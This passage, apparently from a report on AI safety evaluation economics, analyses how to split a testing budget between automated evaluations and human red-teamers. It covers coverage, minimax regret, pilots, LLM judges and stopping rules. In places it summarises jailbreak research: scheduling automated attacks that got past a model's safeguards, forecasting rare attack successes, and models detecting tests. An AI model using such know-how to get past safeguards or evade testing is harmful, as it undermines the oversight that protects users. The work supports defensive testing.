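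How much coverage the developer loses under such a requirement depends on how much the outside evaluators find that its own tests would miss. In the running example, suppose the developer must spend $60,000 on outside evaluation. If the evaluators repeat its tests and add no coverage, the developer has $140,000 left for everything else, and coverage falls to 0.855. If they do the work the developer would have bought anyway, at the same price, coverage does not fall.

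Coverage also doesn't measure independence, which is the main reason for using outside evaluators. A developer has an interest in finding its own model safe, so the same clean result is more convincing when an independent evaluator reports it. A regulator could reasonably accept somewhat lower coverage for that independence. The developer can calculate how much coverage it gives up to comply by comparing the best combination in the list with the best one that follows the rules.

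The size and price of outside evaluations may change. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes plans for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the developer's financial influence. Strict scoring could leave fewer firms to choose from and raise their prices. In November, the Commission's AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. The *Call for participants* includes the question of whether such arrangements should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic. A continuous arrangement would spread the cost of giving evaluators access and teaching them the developer's systems over several releases, while a series of short fixed terms could mean paying much of that cost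 each time.

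## Allocating the budget when the estimates are poor

Every calculation so far has used exact detection rates and severity weights, which no developer has. Rough guesses are often good enough for dividing a budget, but they are a poor basis for saying how much assurance the testing provides.

### How much the split depends on the guesses

The best split of $200,000 in the running example was $77,000 for automated testing and $123,000 for red-teaming. It assumed that red-teamers find novel failures at a rate of 0.02 per $1,000, and that familiar and novel failures are equally severe. If the human rate is h instead, and the severity weights are w_1 for familiar failures and w_2 for novel ones, the same steps give

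A = (200h − 1 − ln R) / (h + 0.023), where R = (w_2 / w_1) × (h − 0.002) / 0.025.

The table changes one guess at a time. The last column shows the coverage a developer gets if it keeps the original split because it doesn't know the guess was wrong.

| What is different | Best automated spending | Coverage at the best split | Coverage with $77,000 automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $77,000 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
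| Human rate on novel failures is 0.01 | $65,000 | 0.850 | 0.848 |
| Human rate on novel failures is 0.04 | $104,000 | 0.978 | 0.970 |
| Automated rate on familiar failures is 0.01, not 0.03 | $75,000 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Familiar failures have 90% of the severity | $129,000 | 0.968 | 0.945 |
| Novel failures have 90% of the severity | $26,000 | 0.954 | 0.928 |

Halving or doubling the human rate moves the best automated spending to $65,000 or $104,000, but keeping it at $77,000 lowers coverage by less than 0.01 in either case. Coverage itself ranges from about 0.85 to 0.98, so the developer can choose a nearly optimal split without knowing whether testing would miss one serious failure in seven or one in fifty.

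The fourth row is an even clearer case. If software finds familiar failures at a third of the assumed rate, perhaps because its grader misses most of them or because the model detects the tests, the best split hardly changes but coverage drops by a tenth.

Small errors in the split barely reduce coverage because the two marginal products are equal at the best point. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Moving $10,000 to the wrong method lowers coverage by about 0.14 percentage points, and moving $20,000 lowers it by about 0.6. Even a developer who ignored all the estimates and spent $100,000 on each method would reach a coverage of 0.930.

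Judgments of severity matter more. Keeping the original split loses 2.3 percentage points of coverage if familiar failures account for 90% of the severity, and 2.6 if novel failures do. Planning for one of these extremes when the other is true loses far more. For example, a developer who plans for familiar failures and spends $129,000 on automation gets coverage of 0.832 instead of 0.954 if novel failures account for 90% of the severity.

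More testing would improve the estimate of h, but it would not show how much more weight to give a novel way to get help with a bioweapon than a familiar way to get malware. The people responsible for the release have to set those weights, preferably before they see any results that make one answer more convenient. If I had a week to improve the inputs to this model, I would spend most of it on the weights.

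### Failures that neither method finds

Failures that neither method can find do not change the best split, but they lower coverage. Suppose these failures form a third class with 20% of the total severity. True coverage is then 0.8 × 0.937, or about 0.75, but a developer who doesn't know about the third class still calculates 0.937.

The error matters when the developer interprets a clean result. If the chance of a serious failure was 50% before testing, a clean result would reduce it to 6% with coverage of 0.937, but only to 20% with coverage of 0.75.

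Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates two reasons for not knowing something. Statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains however large the sample gets, because the data cannot distinguish between the possibilities. The size of the third class is an identification problem, so ten times as much of the same testing would leave it as uncertain as before, and capture-recapture can't reveal it either.

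Manski criticizes researchers who deal with such problems by choosing one convenient assumption and reporting an exact figure. He prefers to report the range that credible assumptions allow. If the human rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.04, and the third class could account for up to 20% of the severity, the original split gives coverage between 0.68 and 0.97. The developer doesn't know enough to narrow that range to the exact figure of 0.937.

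### Choosing without probabilities

A developer who can assign a probability to each possible human rate should choose the split with the highest average coverage. Often nobody can defend such probabilities, and one alternative is to maximize worst-case coverage. In the running example, coverage is always lowest when the human rate is 0.01, so this rule allocates $65,000 to automation regardless of the other possible rates.

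Minimax regret is less one-sided. The regret of a split is the coverage lost by not having known the truth:

regret = coverage of the best split in that scenario − coverage of the chosen split in that scenario.

The developer finds the largest regret that each split could cause and picks the split for which it is smallest.

| Automated spending | Regret if the human rate is 0.01 | Regret if the human rate is 0.04 |
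|---|---|---|
| $65,000 | 0 | 0.016 |
| $77,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| $83,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| $104,000 | 0.020 | 0 |

The answer is about $83,000, where the two regrets are equal. If instead the severity weights could be anywhere between 90:10 and 10:90, the answer is about $76,000, with a largest regret of 2.5 percentage points. The equal weights in the original example were close to the cautious choice.

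Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why regret is often a better guide than the worst case. If every plan does terribly in some scenario, a planner who looks only at the worst outcome will choose whichever plan is slightly less terrible there, even if it is much worse everywhere else. Regret in that scenario is small for every plan, so the scenario doesn't drive a decision based on regret. The same is true of failures that neither automated evaluations nor human red-teamers find, because every split of the budget misses them.

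One fault of minimax regret for testing is that very few scenarios determine the answer. Anderson and Zachary show that a choice along one dimension, such as a split between two methods, depends on at most two scenarios. Here those are the rates 0.01 and 0.04. Adding a scenario in which exceptional red-teamers reach 0.08 raises automated spending from $83,000 to $92,000, however unlikely that rate is. The developer doesn't have to choose probabilities but does have to choose the extreme rates carefully.

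The other fault is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the decision. Take three testing packages with these invented coverages:

| Package | Coverage in scenario 1 | Coverage in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.88 |

If the only options are X and Y, the largest regret is 0.05 for X and 0.06 for Y, so the developer buys X. Adding Z raises the best possible result in scenario 2 to 0.88 and the largest regret for X to 0.08. The largest regret for Y is still 0.06, so the developer now buys Y. The firm selling Y could therefore win the contract by also offering Z, which would not be chosen because its regret is 0.20. Anderson and Zachary warn about this kind of gaming when planners choose among projects from several firms. A developer can reduce the risk by fixing the list of serious options before calculating any regrets.

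Uncertainty can also justify a mix when the isoquants are straight, although known rates would almost always lead to a corner solution. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when a planner does not know which of two options is better, minimax regret always leads to some of each. Suppose that all-automated testing might give 0.10 more assurance than all-human testing, or 0.20 less, and that assurance changes in proportion to the share of the budget. Spending two-thirds on people limits the regret to 0.067 in both cases, while all-human testing risks a regret of 0.10 and all-automated testing risks 0.20. A cautious developer would therefore hedge, unless the set-up or learning costs of a second method outweigh the benefit.

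### Pilots and staged spending

A developer can replace some of the guesses with evidence by spending the budget in stages. The developer first runs a small pilot of each method and counts the new severe failures each finds per dollar, then spends most of the next part of the budget on the method that found more per dollar. The developer then counts again, and keeps some money in reserve for surprises.

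In the running example, a pilot of $20,000 for each method would add almost nothing to the total cost. The developer spends at least $26,000 on automation and at least $71,000 on red-teaming in every row of the sensitivity table, so the pilot money would have gone to the same testing anyway.

A developer can easily read too much into the pilot result. Suppose the model has six familiar and six novel failures. On average, the automated pilot would find 2.9 of the twelve and the human pilot 2.5. If the developer then gave the remaining $160,000 to automated testing, coverage would be 0.764 instead of 0.937. The pilot measured yields while easy, familiar failures were still plentiful. After only about $2,500 more of automated testing, the next dollar would add more coverage if spent on red-teaming. The developer should therefore move money in steps and record the failures found by class.

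### How noisy the counts are

Severe failures are rare, so pilots often find none. If a method finds one severe failure per $50,000 on average, a $20,000 pilot has a 67% chance of finding none. If a pilot finds three severe failures, the true average for pilots of that size could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8.

Comparisons between the two methods are no more reliable. Suppose that, in pilots of equal cost, human red-teamers find three severe failures and automated evaluations find one. If the methods were equally productive, four finds would still split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 62.5% of the time. If one method were twice as productive, it would find more of the four failures 59% of the time, fewer 11% of the time, and the same number 30% of the time.

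The earlier estimates based on strategies seen only once have the same weakness. They were 0.5 new strategies per $1,000 for people, based on five strategies seen once, and 0.4 for software, based on four. Allowing for chance, the ranges are roughly 0.2 to 1.2 for people and 0.1 to 1.0 for software. The difference between the two estimates is too small to justify moving much money.

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, build this uncertainty into the choice. Their problem came from power grids, where engineers have minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible using several imperfect sources of suggestions. For each source, they make the same estimate from items seen only once, then add a bonus that shrinks as the source gets more use:

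f / n + c × √( ln(4t) / n ).

Here n is the number of requests to that source, f is the number of interesting items that it alone has found and found only once, t is the number of requests to all sources, and c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The next request goes to the source with the highest total. A source that has been used little gets a large bonus, so one that had an unlucky pilot gets another chance.

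Early mistakes also partly correct themselves. If a tester spends too much on one method, the problems the other method finds easily are still there to find later. Bubeck and colleagues call this a restoring property. It is a good reason to hold back part of the budget, since a tester with no money left can't go back to find those problems.

Their proofs assume that the sources never find the same items, but software and red-teamers often do. When finds overlap, always choosing the source with the highest immediate yield can give a slightly worse total than the best plan. In one of their examples, one source is certain to find a common item. Two other sources each have a 40% chance of finding that item and a 40% chance of finding one of their own. With two requests to spend, using the certain source and then one of the others finds 1.40 items on average, while using the other two finds 1.44.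 The method also treats all requests as equally expensive, so a tester would have to adjust the totals for price, and the proofs do not cover that adjustment.

### How far a pilot should move the budget

Economists face a similar problem when they divide the participants in an experiment between treatment and control groups. The most precise design, the Neyman allocation, gives each group a share proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes. Researchers don't know those standard deviations in advance, so they may estimate them from a pilot.

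Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that using a small pilot to decide how to divide a sample between two groups can give a less precise result than an even split, however large the main experiment is. This tends to happen when the two groups are about equally variable, or when a few extreme outcomes dominate. Red-teaming results are probably dominated by extremes, since red-teamers find nothing severe in most sessions and a great deal in a few.

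Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, uses simulations based on four field experiments to measure the loss from relying on poor estimates. Relying on estimates from a pilot of 30 people made the average loss infinite in six of nine settings. In a small pilot, everyone in one group can have the same outcome by chance. The formula then estimates that the group has no variation and assigns nobody to it in the main experiment. An even split never lost more than 0.84% in the experiments with two groups.

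Yamin instead proposes finding the range of standard deviations that the pilot has not ruled out and choosing the design with the smallest worst-case regret over that range. With two groups, this means applying the Neyman formula to the midpoint of each group's range. The split stays nearly even after a small pilot, because the ranges are still wide, and can be more uneven after a large one.

A developer can treat detection rates in the same way. In the running example, detection rates of 0.01 to 0.04 for human red-teamers led to spending $83,000 on automation. If a pilot ruled out rates above 0.02, the same rule would put $71,000 into automation. If the pilot ruled out no rates in the range, the split would not change, even if the best estimate had changed.

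Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations out of a total of n. That is 100 out of 1,000 or 400 out of 8,000, so larger studies should run larger pilots but devote a smaller share of the budget to them. The rule is for estimating an average difference between groups, and it is only a starting point for a search. Testers may be able to use larger pilots than this, because a failure found in the pilot counts as much as one found later.

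There is no comparable formula for the reserve. In the coverage model, holding money back doesn't reduce coverage if the developer eventually spends it well. Software is usually easier to buy at short notice than specialists' time, so a developer could hire its red-teamers first and keep part of the automated budget in reserve. But if a new kind of failure appears that only people can explore, money set aside for automated tests won't meet the need. Keeping a few red-teamers on retainer would help by making them available at short notice.

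### Mixing cheap and expensive ratings

Several published methods divide testing budgets. In all of those below, software does the searching, and people at most rate answers.

The closest to a choice between software and people comes from Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. They estimate an average rating, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. A cheap rater judges every answer, an expensive one judges a random share p, and the differences between them correct the cheap rater's bias. The best share is

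p = √( (c_J / c_H) × E / (V − E) ),

where c_J and c_H are the costs of a cheap and an expensive rating, E is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and V is the variance of the expensive ratings. If E is at least V × c_H / (c_H + c_J), the cheap rater is too inaccurate to be worth using and the expensive one should rate everything.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prices a human judgment at $5 and an AI judgment at one cent or less. Suppose people would call 20% of answers harmful, so V = 0.16, and the AI judge disagrees with them on 8% of answers, so E = 0.08. Then p, the share of answers that people read, is √0.002, or about 4.5%, and paying them takes 96% of the budget. For the same precision, the mix costs about 55% as much as using only people, a modest saving given that the AI judge is 500 times cheaper.

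At 16% disagreement, the AI judge would be useless under this formula. It would still agree with people 84% of the time, but a program that labeled every answer harmless would agree with them 80% of the time.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* offers a way to check such a split. The share of the budget spent on expensive labels should equal the share of the estimate's variance that comes from having too few of them. In the example, both are 96%. If the variance share is larger, the evaluator should buy more labels.

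Angelopoulos and colleagues also let p vary between answers, so that the expensive rater sees more of the answers the cheap one is likely to misjudge. In a comparison of two chatbots, this method reached a given precision with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the "expensive" rater there was the majority view of ten AI judgments, and the improvement was smaller on a dataset with human labels. The 40% figure also relied on settings borrowed from similar comparisons, and the gains shrank when the team had to estimate the settings from a pilot of 200 fully rated examples.

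*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several AI judges whose reliability on each question is unknown at the start. Both methods help a developer spend less on grading, which leaves more money for finding failures, but neither helps it decide how many red-teamers to hire.

### Choosing between automated attackers

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses small samples to decide which of two automated attackers should get the whole search budget.

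When pilot results are noisy, researchers can measure how close each failed attack came to working. A prompt that fails once might succeed once in 10,000 tries, and they can calculate that probability without waiting for a success. They then extrapolate from the ten prompts with the highest success probabilities, assuming that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, where p is the success probability of the best prompt among n.

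For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts would each reduce it by a quarter, so even a pilot that produced no successes can be used to forecast that the best of 100,000 prompts will work about 2% of the time.

The forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they were made. Human red-teamers are harder to measure this way, because nobody can run the same person's attempt thousands of times. Replaying the prompts a person wrote would measure only those prompts, not what the person would think of next.

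### Knowing when to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the AI Security Institute's optstop tool, which tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies as an automated test is repeated. The tool stops the test when that range is narrow enough, or when more data no longer narrows it. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. The average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from zero to one.

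Those savings depend on how wasteful the original plan was. They also come from estimating average scores, while safety testers often care about rare successes. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore requires a range five times as narrow. By the rule of three, this raises the number of runs needed without a success from roughly 60 to 300. A behavior that appears on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 74% chance of not appearing in 300. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because their lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tests it separately.

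Stopping early is different from cutting each run short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with at least 10 million tokens per task. Raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated length of task that the best models could handle from about two hours to 14. The effect was larger for newer models, so a fixed limit understates models' abilities more as they improve.

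A developer should therefore cut repeats before it cuts the length of runs. If a plan has 2,000 runs of 2.5 million tokens each, dropping 57% of them would free enough tokens for 57 runs of 50 million. Longer runs do not always help, though. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability at a range of compute budgets, which would also show developers where extra compute stops helping.

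### When old success rates go stale

Past success rates can mislead once a model's defenses change. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, a scheduler could choose from 30 automated attacks and make up to five attempts per request. Ordering the attacks by past success broke GPT-5.2's safeguards for 77% of requests, but the same order succeeded for only 19% after the researchers added a filter that detects harmful content.

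Updating the order after each request raised this to 25%, and adding an AI model to match attacks to requests raised it to 35%. Feedback recovered only part of the loss, some of which was unrecoverable because the filter made every attack less likely to work.

The simpler of the two feedback methods gave an attack's past record about as much weight as five new attempts. Suppose an attack succeeded 60% of the time in the past but only once in ten new attempts. With that weighting and the method's small adjustment for attacks with little data, the new estimate is 29%. If the old record had counted as 500 attempts, the estimate would still be 59%. A developer could discount its old red-teaming records in the same way after a major change to a model's safeguards, although the study covers only automated attacks.

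### When cheap random testing wins

A last question is how much more a developer should spend on a better-targeted test. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares two kinds of automated testing for ordinary software. Random testing picks inputs at random and often repeats the same kind of input. The paper's idealized systematic testing analyzes the program first and never repeats a kind of input, but each test takes c times as long as a random one.

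If the goal is to cover a share x of all possible inputs, systematic testing is faster on average only if c is below

1 / (e × x × (1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For 90% of inputs, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. For 99%, the limit rises to about 37, because by that point random testing spends nearly all its time on inputs it has already covered. In Böhme and Paul's experiments, systematic testing often had to be considerably faster than the limit to keep its advantage.

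People repeat themselves and miss things, so they are not systematic testers in this sense, and the figure of 4.1 cannot be used to set a red-teamer's pay. The pattern is still relevant. Cheap, undirected testing is hard to beat at first but becomes poor value as the remaining failures get rarer.

Böhme and Paul use this pattern to design a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once that is expected to find more errors per unit of time. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. Their hybrid stops random testing after the switch, whereas the developer in the running example should keep paying for automation after starting to hire red-teamers.
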